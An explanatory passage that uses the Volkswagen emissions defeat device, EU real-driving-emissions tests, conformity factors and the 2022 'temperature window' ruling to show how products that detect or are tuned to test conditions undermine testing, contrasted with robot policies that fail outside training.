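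The board then changed the laboratory test to repeat one part of the standard schedule, and NOx emissions rose as the test went on. This was effectively a perturbation test, because the car was on the same rollers but the driving pattern no longer matched the official one. Volkswagen admitted to using the software after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In January 2017, the US Department of Justice announced that the company had agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

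The Volkswagen cars and the ContactBench robots both did well under test conditions and badly elsewhere, but for different reasons. The robot policies had never learned to open the other doors. The cars had equipment that could reduce emissions on the road, but their software restricted its use there. More varied training might help a robot. To meet the emissions limits in everyday use, the cars needed different software and, in many cases, hardware changes.

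The difference also affects what a tester can learn from random sampling. A random sample of doors gives a fair estimate only if the robot behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A car that detects the test breaks that assumption, and randomising the speed schedule wouldn't help if the software could still detect that the car was on rollers. Regulators who suspect deception therefore also need access to the software, penalties large enough to deter cheating, and tests that the product can't distinguish from normal use.

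### Testing cars on the road

European approval also used to depend on a fixed laboratory schedule of about 20 minutes. Since September 2017, new car models have also had to pass a test of *real driving emissions*, in which portable equipment measures the exhaust on public roads. The requirement has covered all new cars since September 2019.

Under the EU's 2016 regulations, the drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes, with roughly a third of the distance in each of three speed ranges, for urban, rural and motorway driving. Traffic, weather, hills and the driver's behaviour vary from one drive to the next, so a manufacturer can't prepare for an exact sequence of speeds. The conditions still have to fall within set limits:

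| Condition | Moderate range | Extended range |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 30 °C | −7 to 0 °C, or 30 to 35 °C |
| Altitude | Up to 700 metres | 700 to 1,300 metres |

Testers divide emissions from the extended ranges by 1.6 before comparing them with the limit. The regulations also restrict how much the route climbs and exclude unusually aggressive or gentle driving. Later amendments have changed some details. Like an operational design domain, these restrictions define where the result applies. Passing the original test was no evidence of what a car would emit at −15 °C in Finland or on an Alpine road at 2,000 metres.

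The road test also began with a looser limit than the laboratory test. The laboratory limit for NOx from a diesel car is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The EU multiplied this by a "conformity factor" of 2.1 for the first road tests, which allowed 168 milligrams. The allowance gave manufacturers time to adapt and covered the measurement uncertainty of portable equipment. The EU later reduced the factor to 1.43, and then to 1.1, or 88 milligrams, under the Euro 6e rules, which began to apply in 2023.

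Manufacturers can still design a car around the conditions they expect in a test. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an update that Volkswagen had issued to replace its original cheating software. With the update, exhaust-gas recirculation, which reduces NOx, worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The court held that this "temperature window" was also a defeat device, because it made emissions control less effective under normal driving conditions in the EU. It also held that the exception for devices that protect the engine could not cover one that would have to operate for most of the year.

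The window reduced emissions control on any cold day, including during a test, whereas the original software had to detect a test. An ordinary road test at 5 °C could therefore have exposed the window, but a tester who drove only on mild days would have missed it. The EU has since given national authorities and independent laboratories a role in testing cars already on the road, so manufacturers no longer choose all the cars, routes and days.
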